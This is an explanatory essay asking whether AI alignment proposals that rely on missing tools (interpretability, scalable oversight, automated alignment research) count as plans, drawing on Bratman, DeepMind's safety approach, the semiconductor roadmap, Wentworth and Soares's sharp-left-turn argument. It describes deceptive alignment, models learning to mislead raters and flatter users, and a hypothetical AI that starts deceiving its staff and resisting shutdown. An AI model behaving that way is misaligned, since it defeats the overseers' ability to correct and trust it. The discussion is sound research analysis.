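# Can alignment research that relies on tools not yet invented count as a plan?

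## What does it mean for an alignment proposal to depend on tools that do not exist?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Many proposed solutions work only if someone first invents something else, such as a way to read a model's goals from its internal workings or AI systems that can do alignment research themselves. Such a proposal is tool-dependent, and the invention it needs is its missing tool. Critics complain that these proposals move the hardest part of alignment into the missing tool without solving it.

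Definitions of alignment vary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) gives a common one that covers an AI's "goals, values, and behaviours". It adds that scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals, if any, today's leading systems have, so most current research addresses only behaviour. This matters for any proposal to read a model's goals, because the model may have no coherent goals to read.

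### Why human judgement may not be enough

Developers steer today's models mainly with human judgement. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training adjusts the model towards the highly rated ones. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call human approval a flawed proxy for good behaviour. In one of their examples, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku that breaks the 5-7-5 syllable pattern, and the model calls it lovely without mentioning the fault.

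Raters can easily check a syllable count, but models now produce a great deal of work that is harder to check. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes the human rater as "fast becoming the weak link", because people under time pressure misjudge long and complex outputs, and training then carries their errors into the model.

Experiments with current systems partly support this. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a study in which 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes wrong without any obvious sign. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden defects. Some ran only generic checks, and some misread evidence of the defect that was in front of them.

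Training on approval can make matters worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared rewarding human approval with rewarding correctness. When rewarded for approval, the model learned to persuade evaluators even when it was wrong. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, and only programs that passed every test, correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the model had no incentive to explain its answers well, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

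Neither experiment involved a system more capable than its judges across the board, so extending the results to such systems is an inference. The opposing argument relies on an old maxim that judging work is easier than producing it. If that held at every level of capability, people could go on supervising systems that outperform them. Evan Hubinger (2020) repeats the maxim in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, but notes that an idea can win approval on first hearing and prove useless when someone tries it. People can correct for this if the failure shows quickly, but if it takes years to show, the idea stays approved in the meantime.

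The method is even harder to apply to AI agents, which take long series of actions on their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs does not reliably catch agents' errors, and that testing before release cannot make up for this because nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance.

### The right goal, and a system that has it

Even with perfect raters, a difficulty would remain. Developers first choose an objective, which is a score for training to increase, and training then finds a model that scores well. Either step can fail. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing an objective that matches what the developers want. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the model to have that goal, rather than some other one that happened to score well in training.

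A chatbot that learns to pander is an example of outer alignment failure. Its developers wanted honest help but chose user approval as the objective, and the chatbot learned to meet that objective.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the two terms and is the source of the usual example of the inner failure. A program earns 1 point for reaching a door in a maze and 0 otherwise, and all the doors in training happen to be red. A program that seeks doors and a program that seeks red things earn the same score, so developers cannot tell them apart by score. If the red-seeking program is then put in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it will competently make its way to a red object instead of a door. This is an inner failure because the developers' objective was fine but the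 program learned a different goal.

Hubinger and colleagues define the inner problem more narrowly than later writers often do. For them it concerns models that internally search through possible actions or plans and pick those that score high on a goal of the model's own. They describe the conditions that produce such models as very poorly understood. Their most worrying case is deceptive alignment, in which a model represents the training objective well enough to satisfy it as a means to some other end, so its behaviour in training would look right. They note that whether a model runs this kind of search depends on its internal structure, not on its inputs and outputs, which is a large part of why people want to look inside models.

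### Three tools that proposals assume

Interpretability methods examine a model's internals to find out what it represents and computes. Hubinger's overview calls them transparency tools. Casper and Mindermann cite work in which such techniques can sometimes suggest what a model internally "believes" to be true. A false statement would then count as dishonest if it contradicted the model's internal assessment, and as a mistake if that assessment was also wrong.

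Scalable oversight covers methods that let people judge AI work they could not judge unaided. *LLM Wardens* (2026) lists debate among these approaches. In debate, two powerful AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge. The hope is that each side will expose flaws in the other's case that the judge would have missed alone. Bengio and colleagues found that methods that use AI to help people evaluate complex work still had limited reliability in early 2026.

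Automated alignment research is alignment research done largely by AI systems. For example, an AI agent might design a test of how often a new model deceives its users, run it and report the result, which people then use in deciding whether to release the model. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that tests designed by AI are more likely to contain hard-to-spot flaws than those designed by people, partly because training on human feedback favours research that appears correct to human judges. A test meant to detect deception can therefore mislead the people who rely on it.

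All three tools exist in some form. They are "missing" in that the existing versions are usually not good enough for what the proposals need them to do. A technique that sometimes identifies what a model treats as true is far from one that can read the goals of a model built to resist being read.

### An agenda, a story, a conditional claim, a bet and a plan

People make claims like "if we could read a model's goals, we could correct them" for different purposes, and whether an objection is good depends on the purpose.

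A research agenda is a list of questions worth working on. The Singapore Consensus, for example, sets out priorities from more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, such as evaluations that still work when a model can tell that it is being tested. In an agenda, the sentence about goals means that researchers should find out whether models have goals, how models represent them and what happens when someone alters them. Someone can include it without claiming that the tool will be invented. The natural objection to an agenda is that other questions matter more.

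A success story is an account of how events could go well, though it may not explain how each step would happen. Around 2019, researchers began using the term to ask one another what their work was for. In the most ambitious story, an autonomous AI takes charge of the world and runs it according to human values. In a more modest one, people use a limited AI for a single decisive act, after which it stops. In a third, AI systems follow their users' short-term wishes and remain competitive with rival systems. In a fourth, world powers agree to hold AI back and let limited systems cure diseases while researchers take their time over safety. In a fifth, a project with a lead over its competitors uses AI research assistants to extend the lead and finish the safety work.

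The running example fits most easily into the story about research assistants, in which developers read the assistants' goals, find a wrong one, correct it, and can then rely on the assistants' research. The story is complete, but it describes a possible route and gives no estimate of how likely that route is.

A proposal that depends on a tool that does not exist makes a conditional claim that alignment would succeed if the tool existed. This claim can be true even if nobody ever builds the tool, so we can test it by assuming the tool exists and checking what is still missing. A tool that reads a model's goal would still leave quite a lot missing. Researchers would also need a way to change the goal, and they would need to know which goal to replace it with, which is the outer alignment problem. And if the model has no coherent goal, even a perfect reading tool would give researchers nothing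 to correct.

A laboratory that assigns thirty researchers to spend three years developing a tool for reading an AI system's goals is making a bet. Its managers think the tool is likely enough to work, or would be valuable enough, to justify the money, even if they expect to fail. A low chance of success doesn't by itself make the bet foolish, as long as not everything depends on it.

People making a plan also commit to what they will do if the bet fails. In the running example, they would name who will build the tool, what test it must pass before anyone relies on it, and the deadline, which depends on when systems arrive that would be dangerous without the tool. They would also name a fallback, such as the company committing not to train its next model until the tool passes the test.

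Because one sentence can serve all these purposes, people can easily mistake confidence in one version for confidence in another. Suppose a researcher is 90 per cent sure of the conditional claim and gives the tool a 20 per cent chance of arriving before the deadline. The chance of success by this route is then 18 per cent, but a listener who hears only the conditional claim may think it is 90 per cent.

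### How the complaint became explicit

Tool-dependent proposals were common before anyone explicitly objected to them. Of the eleven proposals Hubinger compared in 2020, three have "transparency tools" in their names, and at least three more rely on such tools. One of these is microscope AI, a scheme for learning from a model without letting it act. Developers train a model purely to predict data, use transparency tools to verify that it is not pursuing goals, and then use the tools again to extract what it has learned, so that people can make better decisions. Both the safety check and the benefit require these tools.

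Hubinger says repeatedly in the overview that a proposal's prospects depend on what the tools can do, and he doubts that the tools would catch a model actively trying to trick them.

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth described a pattern in "prosaic" proposals, meaning those for systems built with roughly today's machine learning, and credited Hubinger with pointing it out. In Wentworth's account, the proposer outlines a complicated scheme, adds "assume we have great interpretability tools", remarks that everything works better the better the tools are, and returns to the scheme. Discussion then turns to the scheme's particular problems. Wentworth likened this to a shell game in which the hard part moves from box to box and never disappears, and went on to propose using interpretability tools to redirect a model's internal search.

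The post doesn't name any proposals that depend on missing tools or estimate how many there are, so on its own it is an insider's impression. Hubinger's overview provides examples, though it also shows that an author can assume a tool and say so openly. The missing tools aren't always for interpretability. In the same year, OpenAI published a plan that relied on future AI systems to do much of the alignment research.

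A proposal that depends on a missing tool raises two questions. The first is whether it can count as a plan, or is at best an agenda, a story or a bet that people have mistaken for one. The second is how far to trust the optimism that comes with it, when the tool may arrive late or never.

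## What must a proposal contain to count as a plan?

A plan can have gaps and still be a good plan. The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) built a theory of intention around this point, treating intentions as parts of plans that people leave incomplete and fill in as they go. He summarised the theory in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992).

### Which gaps a plan can have

In Bratman's example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening but hasn't decided how to get from his hotel to the airport. The intention is still useful, because his spouse can arrange to meet him and he knows what he has left to work out. It also narrows his choices when he combines it with his other plans. He can't take the afternoon limousine, because he is seeing an old friend then. That leaves a cab or a bus, and he can choose between them later.

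Bratman requires a plan like this to be consistent, both within itself and with what the planner believes. He also requires the planner to fill in the means in time, so that the plan is always at least as detailed as the planner believes it needs to be at that point. Nobody can rationally intend to do something they believe they can't do, so a planner who comes to believe they can't carry out the plan has to reconsider it.

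Under Bratman's theory, a laboratory that is counting on a goal-reading tool can leave the tool's design open for now. How long it can wait depends on when it needs the tool and how long the tool will take to build. If dangerous systems are six years away, and building and testing the tool takes four years, the laboratory has two years to settle on an approach. If its staff think the tool will take eight years, the plan contradicts what they believe and they have to change it. A laboratory that has estimated neither number can't tell which position it is in. A proposal can therefore count as a plan before the tool exists, but only if the laboratory has estimated when it will need the tool and how long the tool will take to build.

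The airport example makes the laboratory's position look better than it is, because cabs and buses already exist. Bratman only has to choose between them later, whereas the laboratory still has to invent its tools. His conditions can also be met by a proposal that is very unlikely to succeed. They rule out intending what you believe you can't do, but a tool with a 5 per cent chance of arriving is not impossible.

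Bratman also thinks it is often reasonable to keep to a plan after a mild surprise, because plans would be little use if people constantly reconsidered them. If he arrives at a theatre and finds that tickets cost more than he expected, he could reconsider, but that takes time and can upset his other arrangements. People mostly handle such cases by habit.

Research on a missing tool will bring many unexpected setbacks. A single setback rarely shows that the tool is impossible, but a long run of them may be a good reason to stop. A laboratory may face that decision only once, so it is unlikely to have reliable habits for making it, and staff who have spent years on the tool may be slow to give it up. The laboratory would do better to write down in advance which results would make it reconsider.

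### Putting the assumptions in one place

In 2022, three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) challenged AI companies to write down their plans. Rob Bensinger wrote *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* to convey a point Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to make, and Nate Soares helped edit it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do.

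OpenAI had just published its approach to alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with it but praised the company for publishing it, and they asked Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. Yudkowsky's impression was that neither company had a plan. Bensinger hadn't checked this with either company, and Soares guessed that individual employees had pieces of plans that the companies had never agreed on.

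The standard they proposed is fairly lenient. A plan can branch where the company expects to learn something important later, and it can blur details that would help others build more powerful AI. But it has to be much more concrete than saying the company will build AGI and then be especially careful. They didn't expect events to follow the plan. They valued writing one because it forces a company to state its crucial assumptions in one place. People can then spot contradictions and, when an assumption changes, work out what else has to change.

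On Bratman's theory, a missing tool is a means that the planner hasn't settled. On Bensinger's, the planner is also assuming that the tool will arrive and work, and that assumption belongs on the list with the others.

One reader replied that a list is not enough, and wanted companies to publish predictions that could prove their assumptions wrong, along with a system that checks them and forces a change of course if they fail. The reader also compared a vague plan to a proof that assumes X but has no step that would obviously fail if X were false. The comparison fits missing tools well, because if a proposal describes interpretability as essential but no step uses it, nobody can work out what the tool has to do.

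Google DeepMind published its approach in April 2025, and it meets much of this standard. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, state five assumptions and give evidence and consequences for each:

- Developers will keep building the most capable AI in roughly today's way, by scaling up computing power and data and relying on learning and search.
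- AI won't stop improving when it reaches human level.
- Nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, but it could plausibly be by 2030.
- AI that automates research could make progress much faster.
- Capabilities won't jump suddenly unless computing power or research effort does too.

Shah and colleagues assume that powerful AI could arrive by 2030, so they favour methods the company could apply to its existing training process at short notice over methods with better theoretical guarantees that might not be ready in time. They also expect no sudden jumps in AI capabilities, so they think the company can test its methods as it goes and leave the risks of superintelligence for later.

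They also describe how the first assumption could fail. Progress could stall, which would make much of their research matter less but would also reduce the danger. Or a new way of building AI could replace the current one, so that many of their plans would no longer fit and they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" the approach. They also propose stress tests, in which a separate team tries to show that an assumption in an alignment plan is false.

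Samuel Albanie, who worked mainly on the assumptions, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* that this work had made explicit beliefs that had been implicit in DeepMind's research. It had also made him ask when DeepMind should abandon them. He thought the company would very probably replan within about five years.

When Filan asked in the interview what would make the first assumption false, Albanie suggested uploaded human brains, or systems built on logic with little learning or search, but said he found it hard to think of good examples. He agreed that the assumption was loose. This makes it more likely to be true but also harder to check, because few developments would count against it.

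The last two assumptions are also in tension. Albanie explained that progress is meant to be smooth relative to computing power and research effort, not calendar time. If AI systems start doing most of the research, research effort could multiply within months, and capabilities could rise sharply without violating the assumption. Shah and colleagues accept that this would leave very little time to react, and say the company might then give AI more of the safety work. So the company can safely put off work on some risks only if it notices them quickly enough, and when progress is fast, doing so may require a tool it doesn't yet have.

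They call interpretability "quite nascent" and say it can't yet do things like catch a misaligned model that is passing its tests, so they use it to support their other methods. They rely more heavily on amplified oversight, their term for scalable oversight. The goal is to judge an AI's output as well as a person who understood all the AI's reasons and could reflect without limit. The ideal is clear, but the paper's summary of the approach doesn't say how close to it would be close enough, or by when. If training still produces a misaligned model, they would rely on monitoring and restricted access, much as a company protects itself against an employee it doesn't trust.

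Shah and colleagues call their approach a research agenda and "a roadmap rather than a solution". It goes further than most agendas because they state what would make the company change its approach. It still lacks numbers and dates for its most important missing tool.

### A roadmap with the gaps marked in red

The semiconductor industry published numbers and dates for things it didn't know how to make. It began producing roadmaps in the United States in 1992 and later made them international. For ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), 839 experts from Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States set out what chips would require over the next 15 years. One target was to shorten microprocessor gates, the parts of transistors that switch the current, from 65 nanometres in 2001 to 9 in 2016.

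The experts coloured each target by how close the industry was to meeting it. White meant manufacturers had a workable solution and were refining it, yellow meant they knew of one, and red meant nobody knew of a solution that could be manufactured. People called the red cells the "Red Brick Wall". The experts warned that it would be a serious mistake to assume that the industry was sure to reach every target.

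They further divided the red targets into two groups. They expected the industry to meet the first group eventually, perhaps late, though they had little confidence in any current proposal. They expected it never to meet the second group, either because a workaround would make those targets irrelevant or because progress would end.

The text gave reasons for many of the gaps. For example, manufacturers had thinned the insulating layer in transistors to less than 2 nanometres, and current was leaking through it. The experts thought low-power chips might need a different insulating material by about 2005. This is a missing tool with a stated purpose and an approximate deadline.

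The roadmap also handled changes well. The 1999 edition had warned that the industry could hit the wall by 2005. Progress then sped up, and the 2001 edition moved the date to as early as 2003. The experts had linked the tables so that bringing a key dimension forward by a year also moved the requirements that depended on it, unless someone decided otherwise. Bensinger, Yudkowsky and Soares wanted companies to carry changes through their plans in the same way. ITRS also defined a technology as having arrived when two companies had reached a volume of 10,000 parts a month.

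The experts said much less about how to meet the targets. They listed a few possible solutions as examples but endorsed none, because they didn't want to discourage other ideas. A document can therefore be strict about what a tool must do and by when, while leaving the method open.

Alignment researchers can't simply copy this. Chip-makers could extrapolate from four decades of steady improvement and measure their targets in nanometres, but alignment researchers have no agreed unit for how well a tool identifies a model's goals.

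A more important difference is that chip-makers couldn't make the next generation of chips without the right material, so a missing tool delayed the product. But an AI company can train a more capable system without the tool to align it, and may then have a dangerous system with no way to make it safe. An alignment plan therefore needs a fallback much more than the roadmap did.

### When nobody can list the later steps

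John Wentworth, who compared proposals that assume interpretability tools to a shell game, has published his own plan and updated it every year. *The Plan* (2021) had four steps. The first was to clear up basic confusions about agency, roughly what it means for something to have goals and pursue them. The second was to build an AI that learns human values and acts on them, and the last two were an ellipsis and "profit!"

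The plan had more content than the joke suggested. Wentworth thought it had a better than even chance of working in time, with AGI most likely 10 to 15 years away. He explicitly based this estimate on the expectation that, within about five years, alignment research would go from not knowing which questions to ask to having a workable set of methods.

Wentworth also had a fallback. If AGI was 18 to 24 months away, he would stop working mainly on theory and build the best solution he could from what people understood by then. He expected this to take less than a year and allowed the remaining time as a margin for error. Bratman's account requires this kind of calculation, because it sets the latest point at which he could leave the later steps open. The fallback works only if someone can tell that AGI is two years away. Wentworth also didn't say how good the improvised solution would have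 to be.

The later versions show how surprises affected the plan. In 2022, Wentworth decided it would probably be better to aim for an AI that accepts correction than for one that pursues human values directly. This changed the second step completely but barely changed his research. He explained why in *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* (2022). He treats a plan in a young field as a forecast of how things might go well. Instead of trying to make that forecast come true, he works on problems that would block many different routes.

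Wentworth chose to work on abstraction. He wants to know which concepts different minds will form when they learn about the same environment, and how to find those concepts inside a neural network. *The Plan − 2023 Version* still has an ellipsis in place of part of the plan, but it shows where this work fits into his proposal to redirect a model's internal search. Researchers would pick the new goal from among the model's own concepts, so they would need to know which structures in the network represent concepts and which human concepts those structures match. Wentworth argues that researchers currently guess at the structures, for example by treating single neurons as the units, and that these guesses break down.

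The five-year assumption did not hold. By the end of 2024, Wentworth had largely given up on the field changing quickly and put the chance of a good outcome below 50 per cent. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, he described one solid piece of mathematics on abstraction and said he didn't yet know what the next would look like. If AGI is close, he would hand some of the work to AI but stay with basic theory until very late, because people need to understand the subject to tell real progress from plausible rubbish. One commenter, who had not followed the work in detail since mid-2024, thought that progress had been slower than Wentworth expected and that he was trying to build a general theory from too few examples.

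Wentworth does well by the standard of the 2022 challenge because he stated a crucial assumption, saw that it was failing and lowered his odds. On Bratman's account, though, Wentworth intends only to work on abstraction, and the remaining steps are a forecast. *The Plan* is therefore closer to a success story with a bet attached, as Wentworth himself more or less says.

Other people use the word "plan" in nearly the opposite way. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is subtitled "Plan A" because it is a recommendation rather than a prediction. It describes the American and Chinese governments delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. But the AI Futures Project can't carry out those steps itself, so its plan doesn't commit it to any fallback either.

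Wentworth's reason for treating plans as forecasts is also a reason to doubt that alignment research can meet a stricter standard. He points out that a high-school student who wants to be a doctor can list the steps, because many people have taken them before. Someone in 1940 who wanted to build an electronic amplifier out of solid materials could not, because the theories of the day didn't work and nobody knew which assumptions were wrong. Any detailed plan would probably have failed. Wentworth thinks the inventor should have done work that would help on almost any route: learning to build prototypes quickly, finding ways to see the electric fields inside them, and studying odd results until they could be reproduced.

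The example benefits from hindsight, since Wentworth knows which discoveries turned out to matter. Still, he is right that a young science can't list its steps in advance, and a standard that required this would rule out a lot of good research.

But the steps are only one part of a plan. Researchers can often say what a tool has to do before they know how to build it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on alignment theory, lists the ingredients its research needs. One is a mathematically defined way to score an AI's behaviour, which could be far too slow to use in practice. Another, optional ingredient is a tool for checking whether an output looks good for the right reasons. If the ingredients work, developers could detect deceptive alignment during training and train against it. ARC doesn't know whether it can make all of them, but the list lets other people see what is missing.

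The inventor in 1940 could also finish late without serious harm, but an alignment researcher may not be able to. This is why even Wentworth set a point at which he would change strategy.

How much a proposal needs to contain also depends on who makes it. When a reader of the 2022 challenge asked for MIRI's own plan, the reply was that MIRI didn't have one for solving alignment and was supporting any idea that offered even a little hope. According to the reply, organisations trying to build AGI need a plan, and MIRI wasn't one of them. The distinction is fair, because a company that trains powerful systems has much more influence than a group of theorists over when the deadline arrives. A company can also include early science in its plan without relying on it. Shah and colleagues, for example, recommend funding long-term theoretical research as a bet alongside their main approach.

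### A checklist

These sources support six requirements for a plan that depends on a missing tool, although none of them lists all six.

- Named tool: say which tool is missing and which step would fail without it. ITRS marked its gaps in red, and the reader who replied to Bensinger wanted to see where each assumption does its work.
- Required performance: say how well the tool must work, in terms that someone can measure. The support here is ITRS's numerical targets. For a tool that reads goals, the measure might be how many deliberately planted goals it finds.
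- Route: describe the work that has to happen now. Bratman lets planners leave later steps open until they need them, and Wentworth suggests working on problems that would block many routes.
- Deadline: say when the tool must work, and count back from there to when people must settle on an approach. ITRS dated its targets, and Bratman's demand that planners settle the means in time requires the counting back.
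- Test: say what would show that the tool works and what would show that an assumption is wrong. ITRS defined when a technology had arrived, and Shah and colleagues propose stress tests of assumptions.
- Fallback: say what will happen if the tool is late and when the switch will come. Wentworth gave both in 2021, and Shah and colleagues have a second line of defence in case training fails to produce an aligned model.

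## What is the objection that such proposals defer the hard problem?

A proposal that fails some of the six requirements may only be unfinished. Critics often have a more serious complaint, which is that anyone who could build the missing tool, such as a reliable goal-reader, would already have done the hardest part of alignment. If T is the missing tool and H is the hard problem, the argument goes like this:

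1. The proposal works only if T exists by the deadline.
2. Building T requires solving H, the part that makes alignment hard.
3. The people making the proposal don't explain how to solve H.
4. So the proposal leaves H where it was.
5. A proposal that leaves H untouched is not a plan for alignment.

Critics seldom lay out the argument step by step, but Soares came close in a July 2022 post on how a range of alignment proposals miss the hard parts. Critics disagree about what H is, and whether the argument succeeds can depend on which version they mean. Soares had described his version in his previous post.

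### The sharp left turn

Soares expects that a developer will at some point train an AI system that becomes very good at things far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and good enough at them to threaten the world more or less on its own. He calls this change the sharp left turn. He predicts that the system's abilities will carry over to the new areas but its good behaviour won't, or in his words, that capabilities generalise further than alignment. His H is the problem of keeping a system aligned through the turn, or of aligning it afterwards.

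His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an animal passes on, including through relatives. Hunger and sexual desire served that end well in our ancestors, who couldn't reason about genes. When humans became able to reason about them, they still didn't eat or have sex for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

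Soares also imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains an AI in many video games and simulations. The AI pursues the objectives the staff describe, lets designated characters remove it from a game and answers moral questions well. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the AI takes the sharp left turn. Its reasoning skills carry over to new areas, but its willingness to let people shut it down does not, and it starts to deceive them when that is useful.

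He explains the difference by comparing competence to a well that systems slide into. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so almost any training makes a system more generally competent. But general competence is useful for nearly any goal, and no comparably strong force pulls the system towards the goal its developers wanted. A competent system also has a reason to avoid being shut down, whatever its goal, so its new abilities work against the habits its developers trained into it.

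The turn doesn't require an AI that rewrites itself. Soares points out that humans far outstripped other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

### The replies to particular proposals

Soares wrote most of the July post as dialogues with imaginary versions of other researchers. Apart from one section of real quotations, he paraphrased their views, and he warned that he was probably misunderstanding some proposals or making them sound sillier than they are. He showed only a few of the dialogues to the researchers concerned. The dialogues are therefore good evidence of what he thinks, but weaker evidence of what others had proposed.

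In one dialogue, the proposal is to train an AI to be truthful, so that developers could ask it whether it was plotting against them and how to fix the problem. Soares asks how they would make it truthful and keep it truthful after the left turn. He compares this with building an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is easy to define as carbon atoms bonded in a particular lattice, yet he thinks nobody knows how to build a system that would keep pursuing it after the turn. Truthfulness is harder to define, because it depends on what the operators believe and on which ways of translating the AI's unfamiliar concepts would mislead them. Here T would require solving H and more, so this is the clearest example of premise 2.

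Another dialogue concerns eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), a problem that ARC works on. The problem is how to extract information that a model may have but not reveal in its answers, such as that it is about to deceive someone. In the version Soares discusses, developers train a second system, the reporter, to report this information. A third system uses the reports to expose bad behaviour, which training then corrects. The hope is that if gradient descent, the training method that adjusts a network in many small steps, can find an intelligent model, it can also find a decoder for that model.

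Soares's first objection is that the model may gain its new abilities by some means other than gradient descent, much as humans gained most of their technology through culture and not through their genes. Gradient descent may then be too slow to correct it. His second objection is that the model's concepts may become unreadable. He imagines scientists scanning mammal brains throughout evolution. They learn to decode vision and do well up to the primates, but then one species invents language and starts thinking about topology. If the reporter does keep up, it is probably a very capable system that has been through a left turn of its own. The developers then have to keep the reporter truthful, which is the problem they started with.

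In a conversation with Soares, Evan Hubinger had apparently suggested finding a training method that produces systems both capable and aligned, then making it public, since few people would deliberately misalign their AI. Soares answers that this assumes a solution to H and also requires that the method align every capable system it produces and that people adopt it. A commenter who had worked on truthful AI thought this reply was unfair, because Hubinger seemed to be discussing how to spread a solution once somebody had one.

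Soares is much friendlier to interpretability. He thinks it could solve H, but only under three conditions:

- The tools still work on fairly difficult concepts inside an AGI that has taken the left turn.
- That AGI happens to have a design that makes it easy to aim at a concept of the developers' choosing.
- The tools give developers such a deep understanding of this alien mind that they can use it to do the aiming.

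He doubts all three conditions. The second is partly a matter of luck, because it depends on how the AGI works, which better tools for reading it won't change. But he supports building the tools "full-throatedly", and expects them to make other plans work better even if they never meet these conditions. He complains that most interpretability researchers were aiming at much easier targets.

Together, his replies amount to a dilemma. Researchers may well be able to build a modest tool, such as one that catches many lies in today's models, but it may not work on the systems that matter. A tool that did work on those systems would be enough, but building it would mean solving H. A proposal seems both feasible and sufficient only if readers picture the modest tool when judging whether anyone can build it and the ambitious one when judging whether it would work.

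Soares doesn't object to every proposal with a missing tool. He expects Wentworth's research on abstraction to fail, but praises it because it would solve a large part of H if it succeeded. He thinks Eric Drexler's idea of dividing AI into narrow services tries to avoid H altogether. By his rough count, at least nine approaches assumed H away or hoped to avoid it. About three that MIRI supported were working on a piece of it, and one or two others might help if they succeeded far beyond his expectations.

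### Could someone build the tool without solving H?

Premise 1 is true of a tool-dependent proposal by definition, though many real proposals are less dependent than they sound. Google DeepMind, for example, uses interpretability to support its other methods. Premise 2 is easier to doubt, because it fails if T needs only part of H or if ordinary engineering can produce T.

A tool that needs only part of H might still be enough. Suppose a lie detector works on AI systems up to the level of a good human researcher but is useless on anything much more capable. It could make the weaker systems safer to use for further alignment research, even though its builders would not have solved H. The proposal would still need a way to deal with the more capable systems, but its authors could explain what the first tool was for.

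Ordinary engineering means improving a tool by trial and error on existing models. OpenMind's staff did this, and all their tests looked good until the left turn. So trial and error is enough only if success on today's systems carries over to later ones, and Soares thinks it won't. Anyone who uses this reply has to argue with him about H itself.

Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, gave the most detailed reply to premise 2 in the comments on Soares's post. He said ARC considers one small step of gradient descent at a time and asks whether developers who have an accurate reporter before the step can find one that is accurate after it. If they always can, the reporter stays accurate throughout training, so it never has to decode a finished alien mind from scratch, as a second AI would.

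This works only if the model changes through gradient descent, so Christiano listed four other ways in which it might gain abilities:

- It might search internally for ideas or strategies that work well.
- Patterns of thought inside it might compete, and the ones that gain influence might take over even if nobody predicted that they would work.
- It might work out how to think better.
- It might create and run new algorithms that bring their own risks.

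He thought some of these were real problems but none was fatal. For instance, he thought aligning an internal search was much like aligning gradient descent. It is harder because training has to teach the model to align its own search, and aligned search has to be nearly as easy to learn as unaligned search. He thought competition between patterns of thought might be trickier, and ARC hadn't made it a priority.

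Christiano hoped that a model that improves its own thinking would try to stay aligned if it had been aligned so far. It could fail, just as people who want humanity to flourish might still build AI that ruins it. He would treat that as a problem for the AI to solve, much as we leave some problems to future people. This is reasonable if alignment has held up to that point. But it leaves part of the hard problem to a later system, so a critic could raise the deferral objection again.

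One commenter suggested that the disagreement depends on where the learning takes place. If a trained model can think, learn and plan for a long time between gradient descent steps, it could take the left turn before the next step. If the developers' own code does the learning, there may be no single turn. The system would learn many things one after another, such as that it is a program running on a computer, and each would almost certainly make it more capable and could upset its alignment. Christiano's step-by-step method fits the second case better.

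### Does H exist in the form Soares describes?

The most direct challenge to the evolution analogy came from Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Pope argues that human abilities took off for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. In his account, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes carry anything forward. Humans got around this by teaching one another.

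He roughly calculates that if a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution makes one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives in culture, culture gathers information about 100,000 times as fast as evolution does. Humanity therefore took off because culture began preserving what people learned, not because brains suddenly became much better.

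AI developers don't waste learning on this scale, because they put most of their computing power into training one large model. Pope says that to repeat evolution's left turn, a developer would have to create a learner inside the training process with a goal unrelated to human values, give it billions of times as much computing effort as the outer process, and leave it unsupervised. He compares this to fitting cars with landmines for hubcaps, since other car-makers wouldn't learn much from the explosions.

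He overstates the difference between humans and other animals. Young songbirds learn songs from adults, for instance, so passing on learning can't be the whole explanation. Something let humans build on what they learned far more than other species do, and if it was a fairly small change in the brain, Soares's account looks closer to what happened.

Pope doesn't rule out rapid progress. AI might speed up its own development by doing AI research, or it might gather new data that quickly makes it better at something like bioengineering. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human case and easier to study in advance, since developers can already experiment with them.

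He also expects alignment to carry over fairly well. He pairs eight alignment techniques, including human feedback, with eleven advances that made models more capable or cheaper to train, and doesn't expect any of the 88 pairs to interfere catastrophically. This is some evidence that alignment methods survive changes in how people build AI. But none of those eleven advances produced a system that could outwit its developers, which is the case Soares worries about.

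Pope's criticism also doesn't refute much of the argument about competence, because that argument doesn't depend on evolution. Many tasks could still teach the same general skills while nothing comparable leads a system to the right goal. In the comments on Soares's post, Pope used a different analogy to argue that learned values can survive a large increase in ability. People who grow up fond of dogs probably wouldn't wipe out dogs if they became extremely powerful. Another commenter replied with the example of a gay man who grows up somewhere hostile to gay people. He keeps his own desires even though his surroundings reward different ones, and he may pretend to be straight until he can leave.

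Steven Byrnes takes a position between the two in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. He presents the evolutionary case that capabilities generalise further than alignment, but argues that human evolution is not a great analogy for the development of AGI. Rejecting the analogy leaves open whether the sharp left turn will happen.

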